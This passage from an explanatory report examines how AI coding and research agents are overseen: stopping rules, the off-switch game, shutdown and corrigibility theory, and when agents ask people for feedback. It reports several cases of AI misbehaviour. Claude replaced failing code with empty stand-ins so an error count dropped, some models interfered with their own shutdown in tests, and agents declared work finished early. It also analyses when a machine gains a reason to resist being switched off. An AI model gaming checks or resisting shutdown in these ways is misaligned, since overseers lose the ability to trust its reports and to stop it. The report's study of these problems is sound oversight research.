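| The questions come in order, and the first "no" ends the work | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Any "yes" leads to the same action, such as leaving the file alone | 2 |

In the shop, the developer can write separate rules for whether old invoices keep their amounts and whether the product page shows cents, because neither decision affects the other. But if the shop calculates refunds from invoices, the right refund rule depends on the invoice rule, so the developer has to consider those two together.

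Questions that data can answer don't add to the burden in the same way. A subagent can check whether a file handles Japanese yen, which has no cents, and the script can then follow the matching branch. The developer still has to write both branches, but nobody has to be available to answer.

The count also includes only questions the developer has thought of. The invoice question was not among them, so even a plan covering all 1,024 combinations would have missed it. Splitting the workflow helps with both problems, because the developer sees the questions the first stage raised and can write the next script for the actual answers.

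### Rules for when to stop

The length of some tasks isn't known in advance, so the script needs a preset rule for when to stop looping. One of Anthropic's example requests is to keep fixing errors until a check passes "or two rounds in a row make no progress". Another is to search for flaky tests, which fail only some of the time, until two rounds in a row find nothing new.

The search for flaky tests can easily stop too early. Take a test that fails once in 50 runs. If each round runs the tests ten times, two rounds give it 20 chances to fail, and the probability that it passes every time is

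0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

If the rounds find nothing else new, the script therefore has about a two-in-three chance of stopping without finding this test. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 runs across the two rounds, so specifying "two rounds" means little unless the user also specifies how much work a round contains.

Researchers who use software to screen scientific studies have the same problem. *When to stop reviewing* describes a rule that ends screening after a set number of irrelevant studies in a row. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* points out that any early stop risks missing relevant studies if nobody knows how many there are. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* therefore measures both how many relevant studies a rule finds and how much extra work it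 causes after reaching the target. A team could test a workflow similarly by planting known mistakes and counting how many the subagents find before the rule ends the search.

A rule can also stop a script too late. If each repair breaks something else, the number of errors may go 10, 12, 10, 12. A script that stops after two bad rounds in a row will keep running if it compares each round only with the one before, because every fall from 12 to 10 counts as progress. If it compares each round with the best result so far, returning to 10 is no improvement and the script stops.

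When Sumner wanted all parts of Bun to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This reduces the number of errors without making the program work, so a rule that measures progress by counting errors would give the wrong result. Sumner then instructed the reviewing subagents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

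*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a stopping rule on 60 questions. One copy of a small model wrote an answer, another criticised it, and the first revised it, for up to six rounds. The rule ended the loop when the meaning of the answer had barely changed for two revisions in a row. It required two because the amount of change went up and down between revisions, and fell steadily in only about 5% of cases. On average, the loop stopped after about four rounds and used 38% fewer tokens than running all six, with almost the same quality.

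More rounds did not reliably improve the answers. The first draft scored about as well as the sixth, and choosing the best draft for each question would have raised the score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gain is probably luck, since the same unreliable model picked the best drafts and scored them. A script should still keep earlier versions, because the last version before a stop may not be the best.

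*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining several stopping rules, including a maximum number of rounds, a budget and a check for lack of progress, because any single rule can fail. It counts a run as successful only if a check confirms that the work reached its goal. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) also warns against treating an error as success. A workflow should therefore report which rule ended it, so that the user doesn't mistake a run that ran out of budget for one that found no more problems.

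Claude Code's limit of 1,000 subagents is a last resort. A loop that starts 20 subagents per round can run for 50 rounds before reaching it, by which point the run may already be expensive. Users can set a tighter limit by including a token budget in the request.

### The case for fixed scripts

According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a model working through a long task in one conversation may declare the job finished after dealing with 35 of 50 items, or lose an instruction during compaction. A script that loops over all 50 items starts a subagent for each one, regardless of the model's assessment of its progress. It can also give every subagent the same instruction word for word.

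*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for keeping the decision to stop outside the model. The paper reports that research agents tended to accept the first idea that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. A loop outside the agent rejected some of these early finishes and made the agent search further. In one run, the longer search ended with the original method still in place, so the extra checking did not improve the result.

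A user can also read a script before any subagent starts, and see the order of the stages, how many subagents it may use and when its loops end. The script doesn't show exactly how a subagent will carry out an instruction such as "audit this file", because the model decides the details. It also helps only if people take the time to read it, and someone who has already agreed to workflows in auto mode has to open it deliberately.

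Once a user has saved a workflow, a team can run the same review on every new version of its code and pass in a different list of files each time. The runtime blocks scripts from using the current time or random numbers, so that a relaunch makes the same calls. The subagents' answers can still vary, so two runs of the same script may find different problems.

The Bun project is the best example of what workflows can do at scale. About 64 subagents at a time translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, for around $165,000. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before the merge, and the team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and having Claude edit them, so the project shows what scripts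 can do under close supervision, with a large set of tests to catch mistakes. It provides little evidence of how they would perform if left alone for 11 days.

In a large workflow, an error in one instruction can also affect every file. Anthropic suggests running a large workflow on one folder first. In the shop, a trial on ten files would cost little, but ten files picked at random would have about a 74% chance of including none of the twelve invoice files. The developer would do better to choose files that handle money in different ways, including at least one that deals with old orders.

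## The off-switch game: what a decision made during the run is worth

The developer in the shop example could wait seven hours for the accountant's answer or rely on a rule written the evening before. A small model from AI safety theory helps compare the two options. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. The answer depends on how much the person's decision improves the outcome, and the same calculation applies to an approval prompt or a sign-off point.

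### The model

The game has one machine, one person and one proposed action. The action is worth U to the person, so a positive U means that it helps and a negative U that it does harm. The person knows U. The machine knows only how likely each value is, and its goal is to get the best result for the person. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
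- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

Without the person's help, the machine can only go by the average value, E[U]. It acts if the average is above zero and otherwise switches itself off, so it gets max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two. If it waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0) in each case, and E[max(U, 0)] on average. The gain from waiting is therefore

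Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the larger of E[U] and 0. If U could be either positive or negative, the gain is above zero, because the person prevents some harm that acting would cause and allows some benefit that switching off would lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain equals the smaller of these two amounts.

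The argument works only if the person's answer depends on U. If the person allows a fixed share p of actions, good and bad alike, waiting has an expected value of p × E[U], which is never more than the expected value of the best choice the machine could make alone.

In this game the machine has a reason to leave the switch working, because it is uncertain what the person wants and the person's decision to stop it is evidence about that. If it were pursuing a fixed goal instead, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't reach the goal once it was off.

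### Live decisions and decisions fixed in advance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a decision by the machine with a decision by the person. Their formula can also compare two times at which a person might decide. In that case, E[max(U, 0)] is the value of deciding during the run, once the facts are known, and max(E[U], 0) is the value of making one choice beforehand for every case. This application is new to this report, and the numbers are only an illustration.

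Suppose an agent finds an old copy of a company's database and could delete it. Deleting it is worth +10 in saved storage if nobody needs the copy (probability 0.6) and −20 if the accounts department still needs it (probability 0.4).

E[U] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Best fixed choice = max(−2, 0) = 0

Perfect live decision = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A user who has to decide before the run should forbid the deletion, which yields 0. If a person who always knows the right answer decides during the run instead, the yield rises to 6.

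Real people make mistakes, and a preset rule can check a condition instead of treating every case alike. For example, the rule might be "Delete the copy if nobody has opened it for a year." The table assumes that the person is wrong 20% of the time and the rule 10% of the time, whether the right choice is to delete the copy or to keep it.

| Who or what decides | Unneeded copies deleted | Needed copies deleted | Average value |
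|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always delete | 100% | 100% | −2 |
| Perfect live decision | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Person who errs 20% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2 |
| Preset test that errs 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6 |

If the error rate e is the same in both directions, the value is 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. When e is above about 43%, never deleting anything would be better.

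The rule does better than this person even if the person answers instantly. Having the person check the rule's decisions wouldn't help, provided the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, the rule would delete 540 unneeded copies and 40 needed ones. The person would object to deleting 108 of the unneeded copies and 32 of the needed ones. Deleting all 140 anyway would gain 1,080 and lose 640, so the company does better to ignore the objections. It also does better to ignore the person when they want to delete a copy that the rule would keep.

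The rule does this well only because the date a copy was last opened helps predict whether anyone needs it. Suppose an auditor phoned this morning and asked the accounts department to keep certain copies, and no file records which ones. Whatever test the agent runs, it will then delete needed and unneeded copies at the same rate, so the test's value can't exceed 0. A person who knows about the call yields a value of 3.2, even if they err 20% of the time.

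### Subtracting the cost of waiting

In the game, asking a person doesn't reduce the payoff. If waiting reduces it by c, a live decision is worth 6 − 14e − c. A person who never errs then does better than the rule only if c is below 1.4, and a person who errs 5% of the time only if c is below 0.7. If each hour of waiting reduces the payoff by 0.2, an answer from someone who never errs is worth 4.6 after seven hours, the same as the rule.

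The gain also depends on how often the answer would change the decision, and a rare harm justifies a prompt only if the harm is large. If only 1% of the copies were needed, always deleting would yield 9.7, and asking a person who always answered correctly would yield 9.9. Asking would not be worthwhile if the interruption lost more than the 0.2 difference. But if deleting a needed copy did 2,000 worth of damage instead of 20, the best fixed choice would be never to delete, and a correct answer every time would be worth 9.9 on average.

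A person can also let the agent start and interrupt it if something goes wrong. This avoids the wait for approval but allows some of the harm. Suppose the person always notices, but a quarter of the damage is done before the agent stops, as with the 125 of 500 emails in the OpenClaw example. The value is then 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 4, so approval beforehand is better if waiting for it lowers the value by less than 2. If an action does all its damage at once, an interruption comes too late and the value falls back to −2.

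Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that asks for approval before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would do nothing unwanted, but it would be practically useless. When they add a penalty for feedback to the game, the best machine probably sometimes acts without asking.

### Fallible people and overconfident machines

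The 20% error rate may be too low. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. If a person let 86.4% of the harmful deletions through and approved every harmless one, the value would be 6 − 8 × 0.864, or about −0.9, so forbidding the deletion outright would be better. An employee guarding the company's own records would probably make fewer mistakes than the testers.

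Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the person is unreliable enough and the machine certain enough, the machine does better by not asking. They think this is sometimes right, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

The same reasoning goes wrong if the machine is confident but mistaken. Suppose it puts the probability that nobody needs the copy at 99%, when the true figure is 60%. It calculates that deleting at once is worth 9.7 and that asking a person who errs 20% of the time is worth about 7.9, so it deletes the copy without asking. At the true probability, deleting is worth −2 and asking is worth 3.2.

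*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this point by proving that, if the person is fallible, a machine has a reason to leave its switch enabled only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be enough. Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that a machine might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain that a person's answer would reveal it.

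A machine that is too uncertain can't identify which action is worth proposing, so designers can't solve this by making it uncertain about everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for an agent that can run any command.

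### When the machine's goal contains an error

People most need to stop a machine when something in it is wrong, but the same error may also affect whether it obeys. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the machine counts the −50 as +54.

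The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. In half of those cases, or 5% of all cases, the result is −50. These results lower the average by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the game can yield at best. A stop instruction makes no difference if the machine treats it only as evidence about what the person wants, because its faulty calculation still favours continuing.

Carey then has the software force a shutdown whenever the person orders one. The person can now ask for the safe action and stop any machine that does something else. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the faulty machine can take a route on which the shutdown order doesn't work. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

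This is a strong argument for having the harness carry out a stop instead of relying on a typed request. The stop also has to reach background programs and subagents, because they could give the agent another route.

A machine has another reason to ignore a stop when the game has several rounds. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 1. The machine proposes a, and the person switches it off. A machine that maximises value would stay on, because it has 99 rounds left to find out about b. This is solved if the person can answer "wait" as well as "off". "Wait" rejects only the proposed action, so the machine can take "off" to mean that no other action is worth trying. Coding agents need the same distinction between refusing one command and ending the run.

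Later proposals build acceptance of a stop into the machine's goals. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deferring to people and keeping the switch available above the task reward. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that give a system no incentive to avoid updates or shutdown. Such goals would help when a stop depends on the model's cooperation, but developers would still have to implement them without the kind of error Carey describes.

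In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with their own shutdown. But Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that in the most comprehensive study the interference came mostly from one of thirteen models, and that clearer instructions eliminated it in a follow-up.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant, but a user who approves a command often knows less than the agent, which may have just read the code. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side only part of the information.

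In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

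If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell from the question which code the assistant has. With version 1.0, running the program is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all cases is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1. With modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which yields 0 or +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. The policy works because the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern. The best assistant in this game therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

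A better prompt would remove the need for this. If the assistant could write "this is modern code" or "this is legacy code" when it asks, the person could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed. This supports approval prompts that state what a script will do as well as its name.

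Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks before running code. If the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person gets fewer chances to refuse. More information never lowers the average result when both sides play as well as possible, but it can reduce how often the person decides, so a designer who wants frequent human decisions has to require them separately.

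*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the operator puts the chance of damage at 30%. The operator's expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the operator would let the robot go ahead if it asked. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and apparently wouldn't change the operator's answer. The robot therefore grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls.

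If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question works as a warning and the operator stops the robot. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that the operator would want to prevent the accident exceeds 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. Tong applies the same numbers to a coding agent that has found a hidden bug that its proposed change would expose to users. Prompts that appear before every routine command can't serve as warnings, which is another reason to ask rarely.

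### Whether learning systems come to avoid interruption

A system that learns from rewards could also learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

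Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do, so that it ends up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether a system has this property depends on how it updates its estimates:

- Q-learning, a standard method, judges an action by its reward and the best action available next, even if the robot did something else. A forced shutdown therefore doesn't count against going outside, provided the software treats the shutdown as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour.
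- Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually came next. The shutdown lowers its estimate of going outside, so it isn't safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having it learn from an action it would have chosen itself.

A practical drawback of the proofs is that the stop button must sometimes fail early on, because the robot has to keep exploring while it learns. The probability of failure shrinks towards zero over time.

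They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily have this property. Developers mostly use these methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so the proofs don't cover today's agents. Pressing Escape during an ordinary run doesn't retrain the model. But if developers later train on stopped runs and score them as failures, a model could learn to avoid whatever preceded the stop, which might be the harmful action or the question that alerted the user.

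Planned interruptions are a separate case. If an operator shuts a robot down every night at two, the robot should expect this and prepare for it, for instance by finishing or securing its current task. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Why instructions can't foresee every case

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem with contracts, which can rarely specify what should happen in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why and argue that the same reasons apply to the goals people give machines. People can't think of every situation, and it takes effort to work out and write down even the ones they can imagine. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to check. Even a simple contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't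 cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

A developer can reduce some of these problems by writing instructions for more cases at the start, though the number of combinations can double with each new yes-or-no question. But the developer can't use facts that don't exist yet, such as the auditor's phone call. For this reason, people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more. Splitting an agent's workflow into stages similarly lets people leave some instructions until they know more.

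People also rely on unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes with a worker whose contract mentions only boxes. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the worker walks around it because law and custom imply that workers shouldn't break things. A current language model would probably avoid the vase too, since it has learned a lot about such customs from text.

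Custom doesn't settle every case. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, breaking the vase may be right. Even then, it may be wrong if the vase is sacred to those patients. An agent that doesn't know whose vase it is can't work this out from general knowledge.

Research on contracts suggests deciding in advance who has authority in situations the contract doesn't cover. A user who leaves an agent running overnight could name a colleague the agent may wake about a deletion the rules don't cover, and tell the agent to leave the data alone if nobody answers.

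## Research agents with no, fixed or self-chosen points for human feedback

A user who names a colleague for an agent to wake at night has to decide in advance which questions justify it. This is especially hard in research, where one result can change what is worth investigating next. Three research agents handle this differently. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch instructs the agent never to ask. Agent Laboratory can wait for a person's comments after every stage. SteER estimates, at each decision, whether a question justifies interrupting the user.

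### Autoresearch: an instruction not to ask

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch on March 7, 2026. An ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, uses it to improve a program that trains a small language model. According to Verdent, which makes coding tools, more than 66,000 people had starred autoresearch on the code-sharing site GitHub within a month.

The person writes instructions in a text file called program.md. The agent edits the training program, train.py. A third file, prepare.py, contains the data preparation and the scoring code, and the instructions forbid the agent to change it. Once the person has confirmed the setup, the agent repeats these steps:

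1. It changes train.py to try an idea and saves the new version.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads the score, which measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It records the result and starts again.

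At five minutes each, the agent can run up to 96 experiments in an eight-hour night. The instruction file also has preset rules for common problems. The agent should fix a simple crash and rerun the experiment, but drop an idea that is fundamentally flawed. It should reject a tiny improvement that makes the code much more complicated, and keep a change that simplifies the code without worsening the score.

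The file contains the instruction "do NOT pause to ask the human" whether to continue once the loop has begun, because the person may be asleep. The person can still interrupt the agent, change the instructions and restart it. The instruction is only a request to the model, so the agent may also stop on its own. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a similar loop in which software sends the agent the word "Continue" whenever it stops, until the user decides that it has done enough, typically after 50 to 200 rounds.

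### What autoresearch can't settle beforehand

The instruction file and the scoring code answer many research questions before the first experiment, but each answer leaves a related question open.

| Research choice | Settled beforehand | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A lower score on a fixed set of text | Whether the score is still the right target |
| Length of an experiment | Five minutes | Whether an improvement lasts in longer training |
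| What to keep | Changes that improve the score | Whether the improvement was luck |
| What to try next | The agent chooses | Whether the whole direction deserves more work |
| When to stop | When the person interrupts | Whether more experiments are worth their cost |

Suppose the researcher wants a model that can follow long documents. By the fortieth experiment the score has improved, but the model has become worse at using anything more than a page back, a decline the score barely reflects. The agent could notice this and mention it in its notes, but its instructions forbid changing the scoring code. That ban makes sense, because otherwise the agent could improve its score by making the test easier. But it also means only the researcher can replace a bad test, and the instructions tell the agent not to ask the researcher whether to go on.

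A preset rule could help if the researcher suspected the problem before the run and thought of a second test to detect it. For example, the agent could run a second test on long documents after every 20 experiments and stop if the two scores moved in opposite directions.

According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), an agent can't tell from its score which directions to abandon or which results deserve a closer look, so loops like autoresearch tend to settle into small refinements of the current best version. The paper's remedy is to store one researcher's preferences, which the software consults whenever it has to choose a direction. This lets the researcher's judgement guide the run overnight, but only as far as they have already recorded it.

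The keep-or-discard rule can also make the agent miss good ideas. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that a similar rule forced its agent into greedy hill-climbing, in which every step has to improve on the best result so far. For example, suppose lower scores are better and the best so far is 1.000. Change A alone gives 1.004 and change B alone gives 1.002, but together they give 0.985. The rule rejects each change on its own, so the agent finds the improvement only if it tries both in one experiment. Karpathy's instructions partly address this by suggesting that the agent combine earlier near-misses when it runs out of ideas.

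Luck causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference, and the scores vary only by chance. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of useless changes that the rule keeps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

Rerunning each apparent improvement would catch many of these. The person can write that rule in advance, because it doesn't depend on what the agent discovers.

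### Agent Laboratory: feedback after every stage

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a person's research idea into code and a paper. The system divides the project into seven subtasks: reviewing the literature, planning, preparing data, running experiments, interpreting the results, writing the paper and refining it.

In autonomous mode, the system goes straight from one subtask to the next. In co-pilot mode, it stops after each subtask, and a person either lets it continue or gives it notes and has it repeat the subtask, for instance to include a paper that the literature review missed.

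| | Autonomous mode | Co-pilot mode |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 15 (five questions, three models) | Two per researcher, probably eight in all |
| Models | GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview | o1-mini, except in the literature review |
| Raters | Ten PhD students, three papers each | The researchers who guided the work, then outside researchers |
| Average overall score out of 10 | 3.8 | 4.13 from the guiding researchers, 4.38 from the outside ones |

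The figure of eight papers is an inference. Four researchers probably took part, because the average ratings for each type of topic are all multiples of a quarter, as averages of four ratings would be.

Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that human feedback significantly improves the research. The outside researchers did rate the co-pilot papers 0.58 points higher than the students rated the autonomous ones. The choice of model doesn't explain this, since autonomous papers by o1-mini also averaged 3.8. But the sample is too small to support such a firm conclusion. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is

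1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/30) ≈ 0.6

The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.8 points. The two groups of papers also had different raters, and the researchers chose half of the co-pilot topics themselves.

But the researchers who guided the agents rated the experiments lower, at 2.38 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the autonomous o1-mini papers. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers wanted. Alternatively, people with a particular project in mind may have judged the result more strictly. Both groups of papers scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

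The comparison is most useful for showing that stage-by-stage feedback is practical and might help. It can't show how much the feedback helps, or which of the seven sign-off points matter.

### What a sign-off costs

Model use cost $2.33 per paper with GPT-4o, $7.51 with o1-mini and $13.10 with o1-preview. These figures exclude the time of the person giving feedback, which could easily cost more than the models.

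The running times suggest which sign-offs are worth that time. With o1-mini, the whole process took about an hour. Planning took less than a minute and finished two minutes in, so rejecting the plan wasted little work. The experiments took 35 minutes and finished about 45 minutes in, so an error in the plan that was caught only then wasted much more.

Some errors appear only in the results. In some runs, every method the system tested scored 0%, and the system ran out of steps before correcting the problem. A person at the sign-off would notice this at once. A preset rule could also catch it by treating a score of zero for every method as a probable bug.

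Newer systems sometimes let a model approve the work. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a critic agent accepts the work at each stage or sends it back. This avoids waiting for a person, but the critic has to judge well. In Agent Laboratory, model reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, 2.3 points more than the human raters did, so the models would have passed work that people considered poor. Current models may judge better than those of 2024, and a team can check this by having people rate a sample of the work that the critic accepts.

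### Newer comparisons

*PaperClaw* (2026) compares two papers from the same system, one produced autonomously and one with human guidance. Both scored 7.0 overall. This is even weaker evidence than Agent Laboratory's, because there was only one paper of each kind, the topics differed and a Claude model did the scoring. A third paper is more informative. It came from an autonomous run that stalled without measuring any results, and it scored 3.0. Human guidance may therefore matter more for the occasional run that gets stuck than for the typical one. If so, a comparison of a few papers per mode could easily miss the benefit.

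*Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Its system, Deep Cognition, lets people guide the research at critical moments. It outperformed competing deep-research systems, which search many sources and write a long report, by 31.8 to 50 percentage points. But other differences between the systems may account for part of the gain. A better test would run one system on the same questions with and without human feedback, and record how long people spent giving it.

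### SteER: calculating when to ask

A system with fixed sign-off points asks for feedback even when it has nothing useful to ask about. In *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, an ICML conference paper, Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026) let the system choose when to ask. Their system, SteER (short for steerable deep research), splits the user's question into narrower ones, researches those and splits them again. In the main tests, it did this over three levels, with three branches at each split.

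At every split, SteER can pursue all the branches or show them to the user, who picks some and can suggest others. It asks if the expected gain is greater than the cost of interrupting:

gain = sum of (execution cost − utility) over the branches the user would drop

cost = C₀ × (1 + earlier questions in this direction ÷ tolerance for this direction)

A branch has higher utility if it covers things the user seems to care about, explores a neglected theme or is likely to produce new information. The execution cost is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the work that the branch and everything below it will take. C₀ represents how much the user dislikes interruptions, and the tolerance is roughly the number of questions they are willing to answer.

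Suppose a town councillor asks whether to replace the town's diesel buses with electric ones. SteER finds three branches: running costs (utility 0.9), other towns' experience (0.3) and the history of electric buses (0.2). It expects the councillor to keep only the first. With C₀ at 0.7 and no earlier questions in the same direction, the decision depends on where the split occurs:

| Level | Execution cost per branch | Gain from asking | Cost of asking | Decision |
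|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.93 | 0.63 + 0.73 = 1.36 | 0.7 | Ask |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 | 0.7 | Ask |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.7 | Continue |

SteER therefore tends to ask early, when dropping a branch saves the most work. Each question also makes it less likely to ask another. In the tests, the user's total tolerance of three questions was split equally between the main directions. With three directions, asking one question in a direction doubles the penalty for the next one there, from 0.7 to 1.4.

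### A weakness in the rule

The formula measures the gain from dropping branches that SteER already rates as poor. But SteER could drop those branches without asking and, by its own estimate, get the same gain without burdening the user. The formula leaves out the real benefit of asking, which is that the user may choose differently from what SteER predicted or add something that isn't on the list.

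Oddly, low confidence can also stop SteER from asking the user. It predicts that the user will drop a branch only if the branch's best plausible utility is below the worst plausible utility of the leading branch. In the bus example, if the model's confidence in each branch is 0.9, the margin of error is 0.07. The second branch's utility is then at most 0.37, well below the first branch's minimum of 0.83. If the confidence is 0.4, the margin is 0.42 and the ranges overlap. SteER then predicts that the user will keep all three branches, calculates a gain of zero and doesn't ask.

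So the rule can lead the system not to ask when it has the least information about what the user would choose. In the off-switch game, by contrast, waiting is valuable because the person has information the machine lacks. SteER's rule is better understood as a way to ask few questions, mostly early on, than as a measure of how useful the answers would be.

### How well SteER worked

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions. They paired each question with one or more invented users, each with a written description and a checklist of five to eight things they wanted the report to cover. A language model played the user and answered SteER's questions. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the reports. Alignment measures how fully a report covers the checklist, and focus measures how much of its content relates to the checklist.

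| System | Information about the user | Alignment | Focus | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Full description | 79.5 | 83.8 | 79.1 |
| Open Deep Research | Full description | 77.2 | 86.1 | 73.2 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research | Full description | 75.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| SteER | First sentence, then answers to its questions | 85.7 | 86.5 | 83.0 |

SteER scored about 6 points, or 7.8%, higher on alignment than the best competitor. Its lead in focus was negligible, and OpenAI's system scored higher on insight.

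The simulated user could see the checklist that determined the alignment score, and used it to choose branches and suggest missing topics. The other systems received the description but not the checklist. The experiment therefore shows that SteER can obtain useful information by asking, but not that asking during the run works better than collecting the same information at the start. To test that, researchers would have to give the other systems the checklist before the run.

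More questions generally produced better-aligned reports. SteER asked about ten questions in a typical run with C₀ at zero, and fewer than two with C₀ at 0.8 or above. The results in the table use a C₀ of 0.7, where alignment reached a local peak. When Ai and colleagues instead had a language model decide when to pause, it asked far more than the three questions the user was supposed to tolerate. They didn't test whether SteER's timing matters by comparing it with a system that asks the same number of questions at fixed points.

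In a separate study, 12 graduate students made 58 valid comparisons between pairs of reports. They preferred SteER's report for alignment in about 86% to 90% of cases and for focus in about 83%. These preferences are useful support because the scoring model agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.34). But the students judged finished reports on behalf of the invented users. None of them had to answer a question in the middle of other work, so the study doesn't measure the burden that the rule is meant to limit.

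The simulated user also answered every question, never contradicted itself and never got tired. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that real users may behave differently, and they don't report how long the runs took. A councillor might start SteER before lunch and return an hour later to find it waiting at the first split. The formula penalises interrupting people but not the time spent waiting for their answers.

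### Letting the user choose when to step in

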